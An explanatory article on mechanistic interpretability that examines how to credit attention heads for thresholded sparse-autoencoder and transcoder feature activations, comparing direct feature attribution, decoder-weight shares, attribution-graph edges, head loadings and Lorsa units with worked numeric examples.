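# Attributing Thresholded Feature Activations to Upstream Attention Heads

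## How do attention heads add up to a feature's activation, and where does the threshold come in?

Attention heads are small components of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another. Features are learned directions in the model's internal vectors, and many match something a person can recognise, such as Polish surnames or questions. Heads supply much of the input to features, so a researcher who sees a feature activate will usually want to know which heads were responsible. A feature adds up the contributions of all the heads, and its activation stays at zero unless the total is large enough. The total divides exactly among the heads, but the threshold makes attribution difficult because there is no single way to divide the resulting activation among them.

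### The residual stream and the heads

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds its result to them, so at any depth a token's vector is its original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Attention layers, each with several heads, alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's vector separately.

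A head's computation at token i has three steps:

1. It multiplies the residual stream at each token j, up to and including i, by a matrix W_V, which yields a value vector v_j.
2. It takes a weighted average of these, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. The weights A_ij are the head's attention pattern, and they come from a separate comparison of token i with each token j.
3. It multiplies r_i by an output matrix W_O and adds the product to the stream at token i.

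The standard example of a head with a clear function is the induction head, which attends from the second occurrence of a word to whatever followed the first occurrence, and copies that. Some heads have several functions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends in three unrelated ways: from "776" to "1" within the year 1776, from "ability" to "interpret" within a long word, and from one line break to an earlier one. A head's credit for a feature on one prompt is therefore weak evidence about what the head does elsewhere.

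Textbooks usually present an attention layer as stacking the vectors r from all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this matrix splits into blocks, one for each head, so the layer's output is the sum W_O¹r¹ + W_O²r² + .... After the multiplication, each coordinate mixes contributions from all the heads, so code that tries to zero "head 5" in the layer's output removes part of every head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares this mistake with the correct procedure on a copying task. The two sets of head effects were almost uncorrelated (correlation coefficient 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

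### Encoders, decoders and the score

A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites one of the model's internal vectors, x, as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has two halves:

encoder: f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f holds one number for each feature, x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and σ is the threshold rule. Each feature has a row of the encoder matrix, which measures how strongly the feature is present, and a column of the decoder matrix, which adds the feature to the reconstruction. A transcoder uses the same two formulas with a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train theirs to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so that it can replace the MLP. Their transcoder for one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model,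 has 32,768 features. On an average token, about 44 are active and the threshold sets the rest to zero.

A feature's value before the threshold rule is its score, which papers call the pre-activation. Its value after the rule is its activation. The difference matters because the decoder multiplies its column by the activation, and so whatever the feature does further on in the network depends on the activation alone. What heads supply, on the other hand, is the score. Because a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, the score of a feature with n heads upstream is

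s = b + c₁ + c₂ + ... + cₙ

where b is the encoder bias and each c is the contribution of one head: the dot product of the head's output with the matching part of the feature's encoder. A contribution can be negative, in which case the head pushes against the feature.

The simplest case is an autoencoder that reads a single attention layer. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) join the vectors r of all the heads in a layer end to end, before the output matrix, and train the autoencoder on the result. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer with 64 numbers each, so a feature's encoder row divides into 12 slices, and head number 5 contributes the dot product of its 64 numbers with the fifth slice. The 12 contributions plus the bias equal the feature's value before the activation function. Kissane and colleagues call this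 linear method of crediting each head with its c "direct feature attribution". In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also train the attention autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models on joined head outputs.

The score has more terms when the feature reads the residual stream, as transcoder features do. Dunefsky and colleagues compute a head's contribution in the same way, but they use the whole encoder row instead of a slice and take the head's output after W_O. The stream also holds the token's embedding, the output of every earlier MLP layer and some constant bias vectors, each of which adds its own term to the score. Someone who cares only about heads can leave these other terms at their actual values and count them as part of b. Some encoders, including those in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), first subtract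 a fixed centring vector from x, which shifts every score by a fixed amount that also belongs in b.

### The threshold rules

Three rules are in common use. The original one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps the positive part of the score:

ReLU(s) = max(0, s)

JumpReLU has a separate threshold θ > 0 for each feature, learned in training. It keeps the whole score above the threshold and nothing below it:

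JumpReLU(s) = s if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

TopK compares features with one another:

TopK(s) = s if s is positive and among the k largest scores at that token, and 0 otherwise

Gao and colleagues define TopK without requiring s to be positive, but they enforce this condition in their code. They note that it hardly ever matters for sensible values of k. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) includes the condition in the definition by applying a ReLU before the selection.

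Suppose three heads, A, B and C, contribute 3, 2 and 1 to a feature that activates only if their total is above 4. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK impose this requirement differently. Under ReLU, the bias is −4, so the score is −4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 2 and the activation is 2. Under JumpReLU, the bias can be 0 and the threshold 4, so the score of 6 clears the threshold and the activation is 6. Under TopK, again with no bias, the 4 is the k-th largest score among the other features, so it varies from prompt to prompt.

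Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) observe in *Jumping Ahead* that an absent feature often has a low score that is still above zero. A plain ReLU lets these false positives through. A more negative bias removes them, but it also understates every genuine activation by the same amount, which is how the 6 comes out as 2. JumpReLU avoids this by deciding whether a feature is on separately from measuring how strong it is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduces a variant of TopK that also ends up using JumpReLU. During training, the autoencoder keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens. After training, it replaces this competition with JumpReLU, using one fixed threshold estimated as the average of the smallest activations that survived. Both the jump and the competition change how to divide credit fairly, but ReLU is the simplest case that shows why dividing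 credit is a problem.

### Frozen attention and the baseline

The equation for s is exact for the heads of a single attention layer, whatever their attention patterns. Attribution is more complicated when heads are in different layers, or when we trace a contribution back through a head to the tokens it came from. An early head's output reaches the feature directly through the residual stream, but it can also change where later heads attend, and attention patterns depend on their inputs in a highly nonlinear way.

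Elhage and colleagues deal with this through a thought experiment that runs the model twice, recording every attention pattern in the first run and holding those patterns constant in the second. Each head is then a linear map from what it reads to what it writes. Normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer, needs a similar step. Its scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so each head's contribution depends on the size of everything else in the stream. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the factor as a constant, which they estimate by comparing the vector's length before and after normalisation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) freezes both attention patterns and normalisation factors, a combination called "frozen attention" here. It also replaces the model's MLPs with transcoder features, which leaves the thresholds on those features as the only nonlinear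 steps in its version of the model.

Freezing attention simplifies the analysis, but a head then gets credit only for the information it carried, given where it attended. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this limitation with a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". An analysis with frozen attention correctly traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" token, but it doesn't explain why any head attended to that token, which is the more interesting question.

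Assigning credit also requires a point of comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, observe that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. They therefore define attribution relative to a baseline, an input that represents absence, such as an all-black image for a network that recognises objects. For an attention head, the baseline is the output used to represent the head's absence. The simplest choice is zero, but it can also be the head's average output over a set of texts or its output on a different prompt.

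The choice of baseline affects how much of the score is attributed to a head. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, while setting it to the average removes only the deviation. Suppose head C in the example contributes 1 to the score on every prompt. Its contribution is 1 when measured against zero, but 0 when measured against its average, because the feature would have received that unit anyway and the 1 is better counted as part of the bias. Both answers are valid, but zeroing is a more drastic change to the model, since a head that always writes something may never have output zero in training. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zeroing, so it treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head when the head's output is removed completely.

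### Three things that "caused" can mean

With zero as the baseline, the ReLU version of the example has eight cases, one for each set of heads that might be present.

| Heads present | Sum of contributions | Score (bias −4) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| A | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| A and B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 3 | −1 | 0 |
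| A, B and C | 6 | 2 | 2 |

We can find each head's share of the score by looking at the head alone, but this doesn't work for the activation. ReLU(3 − 4), ReLU(2 − 4) and ReLU(1 − 4) are all 0, while the activation with all three heads present is ReLU(3 + 2 + 1 − 4) = 2. Applying a third of the bias to each head instead gives 5/3, 2/3 and 0, which sum to 7/3 rather than 2. Dividing credit for an activation is a problem because the ReLU of a sum is generally not the sum of the ReLUs.

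So "which head caused this feature?" is ambiguous, and the example has a different answer for each reading.

Attributing a feature's activation to heads may mean asking how much of the score each head supplied. Once the baseline is fixed, this question has a definite answer. Head A supplied 3, B supplied 2 and C supplied 1, and the bias accounts for the rest.

It may mean which head supplied the activation. The heads put in 6 units and the bias absorbed 4, so only 2 are left to divide among the heads, and any division depends on how much of the loss each head bears. Splitting the loss in proportion to what each head put in gives A a credit of 1, B 2/3 and C 1/3. Splitting it equally gives A 5/3, B 2/3 and C −1/3, even though C only ever pushed the feature up. Both divisions sum to 2, so requiring the credits to add up to the activation doesn't determine which to use. Rejecting equal shares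 because of the negative credit seems reasonable, but it relies on a separate view about what fair credit should be like.

Or the question may be which head made the feature fire at all. The table shows that the feature is on when A and B are both present and off otherwise, so each is necessary and the difference in size between them doesn't matter. C has no influence on whether the feature fires, even though it supplied a sixth of the heads' total input and doubles the activation from 1 to 2 when A and B are present.

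## What does the linear decomposition by head measure?

The easiest thing to compute about a feature is how much of its score each head supplied. Direct feature attribution, or DFA, does this. Kissane and colleagues named it by analogy with direct logit attribution, an older technique that credits parts of a model with their contributions to the final score for an output word. In symbols, the credit of head h is

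c_h = w_h · r_h

where r_h is the head's output before the output matrix and w_h is its slice of the feature's encoder row. In the running example, the credits are therefore 3 for head A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The calculation needs one run of the model and one dot product per head. It also has a built-in baseline of zero, since c_h is exactly what the score loses if r_h becomes zero.

### Following a credit back to earlier tokens

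A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors from the tokens it attends to, so the head's credit splits further, by source token:

c_h = Σ_j A_j (w_h · v_j)

Here A_j is the head's attention weight on token j and v_j is the value vector at that token. Suppose head A divides its attention equally between two tokens, x and y, whose value vectors have dot products of 5 and 1 with the encoder slice. Then x gets a credit of 2.5 and y gets 0.5, which add up exactly to the head's contribution of 3. This split treats the attention weights as fixed. But the weights always sum to one, so masking y would move all the attention to x and raise the contribution from 3 to 5, which means y's presence lowers the score even though its credit is positive.

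With attention patterns and normalisation factors frozen, the same arithmetic works repeatedly through the model. Kissane and colleagues call this recursive direct feature attribution:

1. Choose an active attention feature at some token and split its score by source token.
2. At a source token with a large credit, use another autoencoder to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of features plus an error term, and credit each of them.
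3. Choose one of these residual-stream features and split its own score among the embeddings and the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP layers.
4. Where an attention layer has a large credit, rewrite its output as features of that layer's autoencoder and credit those.
5. Choose one of them and start again from the first step, at the source token.

The recursion stops at MLP layers, because their activation functions are nonlinear.

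Kissane and colleagues try this in GPT-2 Small on the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", starting from a feature in layer 10. Among the source tokens, "is" has a credit of 0.52, "friend" 0.31, "Dave" 0.11 and the beginning-of-text marker −0.27. At "is", the error term, which has no interpretation, has the largest credit (0.13), and residual-stream feature 8758 has 0.06. Splitting that feature's score attributes 3.14 to the MLP in layer 5, where the tracing stops, 2.61 to the attention layer in layer 2 and 2.21 to the one in layer 3. In layer 2 they find a feature that activates on words following "Dave". They conclude that the model carries information about Dave to the end of the prompt through "is".

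This is a plausible route, but the numbers don't measure how much of the original score came through it. The 0.06 is in units of the layer 10 feature's score, while the 2.61 is in units of feature 8758's score. Converting between them requires accounting for the threshold again, because a feature passes on its activation, while the next step splits its score into credits. If the intermediate feature were the one in the running example, it would pass on an activation of 2, but the next step would assign credits of 3, 2 and 1, which total 6. Anyone multiplying credits along a path would have to decide how to handle a gap like this 4-unit one at every feature along the path.

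### Is the ReLU irrelevant when the feature is active?

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) introduced DFA in a blog post, *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*. A reader, Ali Shehper, objected in the comments that a feature's activation is the output of a ReLU, which is nonlinear, so it isn't clear that we can find each head's contribution to the activation. Kissane and colleagues replied that they always use the value before the ReLU, which is linear in the head outputs and equals the activation whenever the feature is active. They edited the post to make this clear.

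The reply is right about the activation's value, since the score and the activation are both 2 in the example. It is also right about small changes to the input. As long as the feature stays active, reducing any head's contribution by half a unit reduces the activation by half a unit.

However, the credits of 3, 2 and 1 sum to 6, while the activation is 2. The score, which equals the activation here, also includes the bias of −4, which DFA doesn't assign to any head. Listing the bias as a fourth contributor with a credit of −4, as one version of integrated gradients does, would make the total correct, but it wouldn't determine how much of the activation each head is responsible for. If the bias were positive, the heads' credits would sum to less than the activation.

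Part of the problem is that a credit compares the actual input with a baseline. When all three heads go to zero, the score falls from 2 to −4, and DFA divides this drop of 6 exactly among the heads. The activation falls only from 2 to 0, because the ReLU turns the −4 into 0. The reply covers only the actual input, where the score and the activation are both 2.

The reply also doesn't help explain why a feature is active on some inputs and not on others. Suppose heads A and C contribute 3 and 1 on every prompt, while B contributes 2 on some prompts and nothing on the rest. The score is then either 2 or 0, and the feature is active exactly when B contributes. B explains why the feature fires where it does, but DFA ranks A first on every active prompt. DFA can still identify B if we also run it on the inactive prompts, where the credits for A, B and C are 3, 0 and 1, because only B's credit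 differs. This amounts to changing the baseline to the heads' outputs on a prompt where the feature is off.

### What does a 94% share mean?

Credits on a single prompt say little about how a feature works in general, so Kissane and colleagues summarise them over 10 million tokens. At every token t where the feature is active, they square each head's contribution. A head's share is the sum of its own squares divided by the sum of everyone's:

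share of head h = Σ_t c_h(t)² / Σ_t Σ_k c_k(t)²

They call this the "fraction of variance explained", but the usual statistic of that name measures variation around an average. This one doesn't subtract the average, so a head that contributes the same amount at every token can have a large share. Squaring also removes the sign, so two heads that contribute +5 and −5 at every token would get equal shares, even though together they add nothing to the score.

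Squaring also favours large contributions. In the example, A, B and C contribute 3, 2 and 1, which are 50%, 33% and 17% of the heads' total of 6. The squares are 9, 4 and 1, so the shares become 64%, 29% and 7%. Neither set of percentages divides up the activation, because both are calculated without the bias and the ReLU. Even if B alone decides whether the feature fires, as in the case above, its share of the squared total is still 29%.

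The clearest result with this measure concerns a feature in GELU-2L, a two-layer language model built for interpretability research. The feature represents "'board' is next by induction", and activates on a word that came just before "board" earlier in the text, such as the second "black" in a passage that has already mentioned a blackboard. It doesn't activate merely because "board" is likely. The feature stayed off when Kissane and colleagues gave the model a sentence about a student running fingernails down "a chalk", but activated when they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence.

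Head 1.6 (layer 1, head 6, numbered from zero) has a 94% share. Kissane and colleagues conclude that this head produces the feature almost entirely, but the 94% figure alone supports only a weaker conclusion. If one other head contributed a quarter as much as head 1.6 and the rest contributed nothing, head 1.6 would have a 94% share while supplying 80% of the total. If the layer's seven other heads each contributed the same amount as each other, head 1.6 could have a 94% share while supplying only about 60% of the total.

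Other evidence supports the conclusion. Head 1.6 behaves as an induction head on random repeated text, and this feature needs induction. Most of the credit comes from earlier "board" tokens, whose share exceeds 99.9% when the feature's activation is above 5. How we handle the threshold also matters less here, because if one head supplies nearly everything, any method that gives no credit to heads that contribute nothing will give nearly all the credit to that head.

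Even here, DFA misses part of the mechanism. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* describes an experiment that removed the repetition from a text, then swapped the outputs of individual components between the original and altered versions. The researchers found that the feature needs the output of head 0.2, in the first layer. This head records at each token what the previous token was, and an induction head uses that record to find where to copy from. Head 0.2 therefore influences where head 1.6 attends, but DFA can't attribute any of the feature's activation to that influence because it treats head 1.6's attention as fixed.

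A second feature in the same model, active "in a question starting with 'Which'", depends on several heads. Three of them have shares above 10%, and all three mainly carry information from "Which" tokens. Across all heads, "Which" tokens account for more than half of the sum of squares, and for over 95% when the activation is above 2. In one text with two occurrences of "Which", however, head 1.7 attended mostly to the more recent one, while head 1.3 attended about equally to both.

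The post leaves open whether this is one feature that the model spreads across heads or a sum of slightly different features from different heads. DFA can't settle this, because both are compatible with the same credits. The choice of attribution method matters much more for features like this one than for "board", because the activation must be divided among several substantial contributions.

### Decoder weights as a measure of credit

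Kissane and colleagues also have a method that requires no text at all. Their autoencoder reconstructs the joined head outputs, so each feature's decoder column divides into one slice per head, just as its encoder row does. They take the length of each slice as a "proxy for how strongly each head writes this feature". If d_h is the slice for head h, its weight-based attribution is

‖d_h‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖ + ... + ‖dₙ‖)

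For a feature with two decoder slices of lengths 0.8 and 0.6, the heads get 57% and 43%. The percentages sum to 100, are never negative, and are the same for every prompt.

This makes the method convenient for surveying a whole model. Kissane and colleagues used it to find the ten features most associated with each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, and read through them. All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks. Head 10.2, for instance, had features for copying digits and for completing web addresses. They checked this without relying on the autoencoder by removing each head in layer 10 in turn, and found that removing head 10.2 did the most damage on both tasks. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (2024) reports a similar match for a feature that predicts a hyphen by induction, whose decoder weights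 point mostly to head 5.5, a known induction head.

A larger test covered the 586 features in GELU-2L with a weight-based attribution of at least 60% to head 1.6. If these are induction features, each should stay off before the first appearance of the word it predicts and come on before later appearances. 450 of them passed this test more than 60% of the time, compared with only 3 of 500 features with less than 10% attribution to head 1.6. Removing head 1.6 also turned off nearly all of the 450. Decoder weights evidently indicate which head a feature depends on, at least when one head is dominant. But the test compares features at the two extremes, so it is much weaker evidence for features that depend on several heads. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that their survey of heads leaves out behaviour that depends on several heads.

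The two methods also differ in what they describe. DFA describes what goes into the score. The decoder acts only after the threshold, when it multiplies each slice by the activation to rebuild the corresponding head's output. A long decoder slice therefore means that the feature accounts for a large part of that head's output, but not necessarily that the head's output activated the feature.

The two methods disagree about the "Which" feature. DFA indicated that head 5 in layer 1 was important, but the decoder weights indicated that it wasn't. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* describes this as a "weird anomaly" that was not fully understood. After accepting the authors' reply about the ReLU, Shehper suggested that the ReLU might explain this discrepancy too.

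This seems unlikely, because the ReLU isn't part of either calculation. DFA uses the score, and the summary includes only tokens where the feature is active, where the ReLU changes nothing. The decoder norms don't depend on any input. But the two methods need not agree, because DFA combines the encoder with the heads' actual outputs, while the weight-based method uses only the decoder.

Head 5 could have a large contribution and a short decoder slice for several reasons. The encoder detects the feature and the decoder reconstructs the head outputs, so training can give them different weights. If head 5's output is a reliable sign of a "Which" question, the encoder may weight it heavily while other features reconstruct most of it. Alternatively, head 5 may produce large outputs, which would raise its contribution without affecting the decoder norms. It may also add a roughly constant amount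 to the score, which the sum-of-squares measure counts in full even though the encoder bias cancels it.

The ReLU could still have contributed indirectly by shaping the encoder and the bias during training. That would explain how the encoder and decoder came to differ, but it wouldn't mean that DFA had miscalculated head 5's contribution to the score. Comparing the length of head 5's encoder slice with that of its decoder slice would help separate these explanations, as would measuring the head's share of the squares after subtracting its average contribution.

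## How do attribution graphs assign credit to heads?

DFA divides the score of one feature among heads. Attribution graphs apply the same kind of linear arithmetic to every active feature on a prompt to trace how a model gets from the prompt to its next word. However, the arrows in these graphs run from feature to feature and leave out the heads that carry the information.

### Edges between features

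Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs on a version of the model with frozen attention and with transcoder features in place of the MLPs. The nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the candidate output words, and error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the "virtual weight" between the two features: the amount by which the target's score rises when the source's activation rises by one. To calculate it, we take the source's decoder vector, send it through every frozen head and residual connection that leads to the target, and take the dot product of the result with the target's encoder vector. A source with an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 has an edge of 2. The transcoders in these graphs are "cross-layer",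 which means that a feature has a separate decoder vector for each MLP layer it writes to, and the virtual weight adds up the effects of all of them.

Embeddings and error nodes have edges of the same kind, so a feature's incoming edges sum to its score. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU and an encoder without a bias, so the edges in the running example sum to 6. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the edge formula to a Gemma 3 model, describes the sum as "a complete additive explanation" of how earlier representations influence later ones. This description is correct for the score but, as with DFA, not for the activation.

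Edges and DFA credits are two ways of adding up the same numbers. Suppose heads A, B and C are in one layer, and everything they carry comes from two earlier features, p and q:

| | Through A | Through B | Through C | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From p | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| From q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| DFA credit | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

An attribution graph contains only the right-hand column and DFA gives only the bottom row, so finding out which head carried what from p requires the individual cells.

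Much of this method comes from Dunefsky and colleagues (2024). For two transcoder features at the same token, they defined the edge as the source feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the target's encoder vector. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same on every prompt. For connections between tokens, they split each head's contribution by source token, as DFA does. They then searched backwards from a feature, keeping only the largest contributions at each step. This search identifies heads on the strongest routes, but it doesn't divide the whole edge among them.

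In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined transcoders with autoencoders on the attention outputs. They proved that the credits of a graph's starting nodes sum to the activation of its final node. They defined each activation in the graph as the ReLU of a weighted sum of earlier activations, so any bias would have to count as a starting node.

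One of their cases shows why it matters which source a head carries. A feature in GPT-2 Small activates inside square brackets, and its main input is an opening-bracket feature from the first MLP layer. In the template "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", this input supplies 104.1% of the activation at "1", 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". The figure at "3" is so high because a closing-bracket feature, active once the inner bracket closes, suppresses the activation. On average, 83.8% of the opening-bracket contribution comes through a single head, and the suppression goes through the same head. Giving that head a single credit at "3" would cancel most of one effect against the other and greatly understate the head's involvement.

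### Why an edge hides its heads

When several layers separate two features, Ameisen and colleagues write the virtual weight between them as a sum over every possible path. At each layer along a path, information either stays where it is in the residual stream or passes through a head.

The number of sequences grows exponentially with the distance between the features. A model with 12 heads per layer offers 13 options at each layer, which makes 169 sequences over two layers and 371,293 over five. The true number of paths is larger, because a head can also bring information from different tokens. The total takes little compute, since one backward pass from the target handles all the heads in a layer together, but listing the separate terms becomes impractical. Kamath and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders don't solve this problem, but think a search algorithm might find the important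 paths.

Even a complete list of paths doesn't determine how much credit each head should get. When a path passes through two heads, removing either one breaks it, so there is no obvious way to divide its contribution between them. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) recompute the edge with one head blocked and credit that head with the difference. Suppose an edge of 4 consists of 2 through head D alone, 1 through head E alone, and 1 through D and then E. Blocking D removes 3 and blocking E removes 2, so the credits sum to 5 because the path through both heads is counted twice. The credits therefore aren't shares of the edge, although each correctly measures how much of the edge passes through that head.

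Assigning credit to heads this way takes several hours per graph on ordinary GPT-2. Draye and colleagues reduced this to several minutes by retraining the model so that only 0.22% of its possible attention connections were active, with almost no loss of accuracy in predicting text. Across ten graphs, it took 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the credit on an edge than in the original model. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the credit on the connection from "large" features to the output "small", compared with more than forty in the original. The smaller count describes the retrained model, so it doesn't show that only five heads mattered in ordinary GPT-2.

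### Forcing one attention layer per edge

Kamath and colleagues instead place features so close together that no edge can pass through more than one attention layer. This eliminates chains of heads, though several heads in the same layer may still share an edge. The researchers tried three ways of placing the features.

One uses multi-token transcoders, which replace an attention layer. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe how these work:

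1. An encoder reads the residual stream at each source token and computes feature activations.
2. Each feature has a learned list of weights, one for each head in the layer. The transcoder uses them to mix the heads' attention patterns into a single pattern for that feature.
3. This pattern moves the feature's activation to later tokens, where a decoder writes the result.

For example, if a feature has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two heads, and these heads give attention of 0.5 and 0.1 to a source token, 0.38 of the feature's activation reaches the later token. The weights are the same on every prompt and can be negative. In an 18-layer model, many features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the one before.

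Credit here goes to a fixed combination of heads. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error, and the features looked harder to interpret. This is moderate evidence that combinations describe the layer better than individual heads do.

Another option is to train autoencoders on the output of each attention layer, as Kissane and colleagues did, and add the resulting features to the graph. These features have no fixed assignment to heads, so each head's credit has to be calculated with DFA for the given prompt. Jermyn and colleagues found that adding these features made graphs only moderately easier to interpret, because many were similar to existing features or easy to guess from them.

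Kamath and colleagues train autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges between features in adjacent layers. They chose this approach because the other two methods accumulate errors from layer to layer, until error nodes dominate the graph. The disadvantage is that edges now have to cross the model's original MLPs, which aren't linear. The MLP part of an edge is therefore a gradient, which describes small changes around one input and may be hard to interpret or specific to that prompt.

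Researchers still use transcoder graphs and are working to reduce their errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) evaluates graphs by the fraction of influence from the prompt to the output that avoids error nodes. Allocating active features flexibly across layers raised this fraction by 0.04 compared with giving each layer a fixed number. Even a graph with a perfect score on this measure may not show which heads carried its edges.

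### Head loadings

With autoencoders at every layer, an edge has three parts: one through the residual connection, one through the MLP and one through attention. The attention part is a sum over the heads in a single layer. Kamath and colleagues call each head's term its "head loading", which differs from the fixed weights in a multi-token transcoder because it depends on the prompt:

loading of head h = a_s × a_t × (v_t · W_O W_V v_s) × A_h

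Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, and v_s and v_t are their decoder vectors. W_O and W_V are the head's output and value matrices, so W_O W_V v_s is what the head would write if it gave all its attention to a source with an activation of 1. The dot product with v_t measures how far this output points in the target's direction. A_h is the head's attention weight from the target's token to the source's token. If both activations are 2, the dot product is 1.5 and the attention weight is 0.5, the loading is 3.

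The formula leaves out the target's encoder because Kamath and colleagues regard the encoder of a residual-stream autoencoder as only a tool for finding which features are active. In a transcoder graph, the encoder is part of the replacement model, so it belongs in the edge. DFA also uses the encoder, because the encoder determines the score.

The two methods can therefore rank heads differently. Suppose the target's encoder vector is (1, 0), its decoder vector is (0.6, 0.8), and heads A, B and C write (3, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 2). The usual DFA credits, computed with the encoder vector, are 3, 2 and 1. If a single source feature accounts for everything the heads write, and the target's activation is 2, the head loadings are 3.6, 2.4 and 4.4. Head C moves from last to first because it writes mostly in the second dimension, where the decoder vector has a large component and the encoder vector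 has none. An encoder vector may work better without that component, for example if other features often write in the same direction. C's high loading then accurately describes what the head wrote, but is misleading as an explanation of why the feature activated.

Multiplying by a_t scales every loading into the target by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the heads rank. The threshold matters only because it determines whether a_t is zero, and therefore whether the target is in the graph. The loadings would not show that the feature in the running example needs both A and B to activate. If the feature stays off, all its loadings are zero, even for heads that suppressed it.

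Head loadings are still useful for finding differences that edges don't show. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. A feature for plausible properties is active in the first case, and a feature for discordant statements in the second. Both receive strong input from features on the "banana" token, many of them generic. Kamath and colleagues could not clearly tell from the edges why the outcomes differed, but the head loadings showed that different sets of heads carried the information in the two cases. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits and the other when it doesn't, and changing the colour features that these heads read could reverse the answer. Ignoring the encoder probably matters little for a contrast this clear, but it is a more serious concern when ranking heads within the same set.

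### Heads, combinations and learned units

Luger and colleagues instead start with a single head, which they study using a tool called HeadVis. For any two tokens, HeadVis splits what the head moves between them into pairs of features, one that the head reads and one that it writes. It also splits the attention score into pairs. In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest pair in what the head moves connects "current token is a line break" to "say a line break", while the attention score depends on matching vowel sounds. HeadVis thus assigns credit to interactions inside a single head.

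These credits don't necessarily reveal the rule a head follows. The head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from "776" to "1" in 1776 does the same for other years, and its largest feature pairs suggest it should do this for any year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

A single head may also be the wrong unit. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace each attention layer with thousands of smaller units, a design they call Lorsa. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace a layer's 12 heads. Each unit writes in only one direction, and its strength at token i is

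z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j)

where x_j is the residual stream at token j, w_v is the direction the unit reads, and A_ij is its attention weight. This splits exactly by source token, as DFA does, but without having to add up several heads with different attention patterns. Groups of 64 units share the weights that determine where they attend, which He and colleagues consider a significant limitation because the units aren't fully independent.

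He and colleagues report that about 25% of the units correspond to several of the original heads. One unit that copies the word "you" is split almost equally between two heads in the same layer. Luger and colleagues (2026) nevertheless say they know of no confirmed case in a real language model of a feature spread across heads, by which they mean behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. The "you" unit doesn't fit this definition, because both of its heads are recognisable induction heads. It does show that attributing a behaviour to one head can miss half of the mechanism.

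*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool that draws attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, with Lorsa units as nodes alongside transcoder features. The tool also lists the feature pairs that led each unit to attend where it did. Credit in these graphs goes to learned units, so assigning it to the model's actual heads requires a further step of matching units to heads. The units can also be too narrow. Luger and colleagues point out that when each unit writes in one direction, a general behaviour such as copying is split among many units, and He and colleagues find separate copying units for "you", for last names and for abbreviations.

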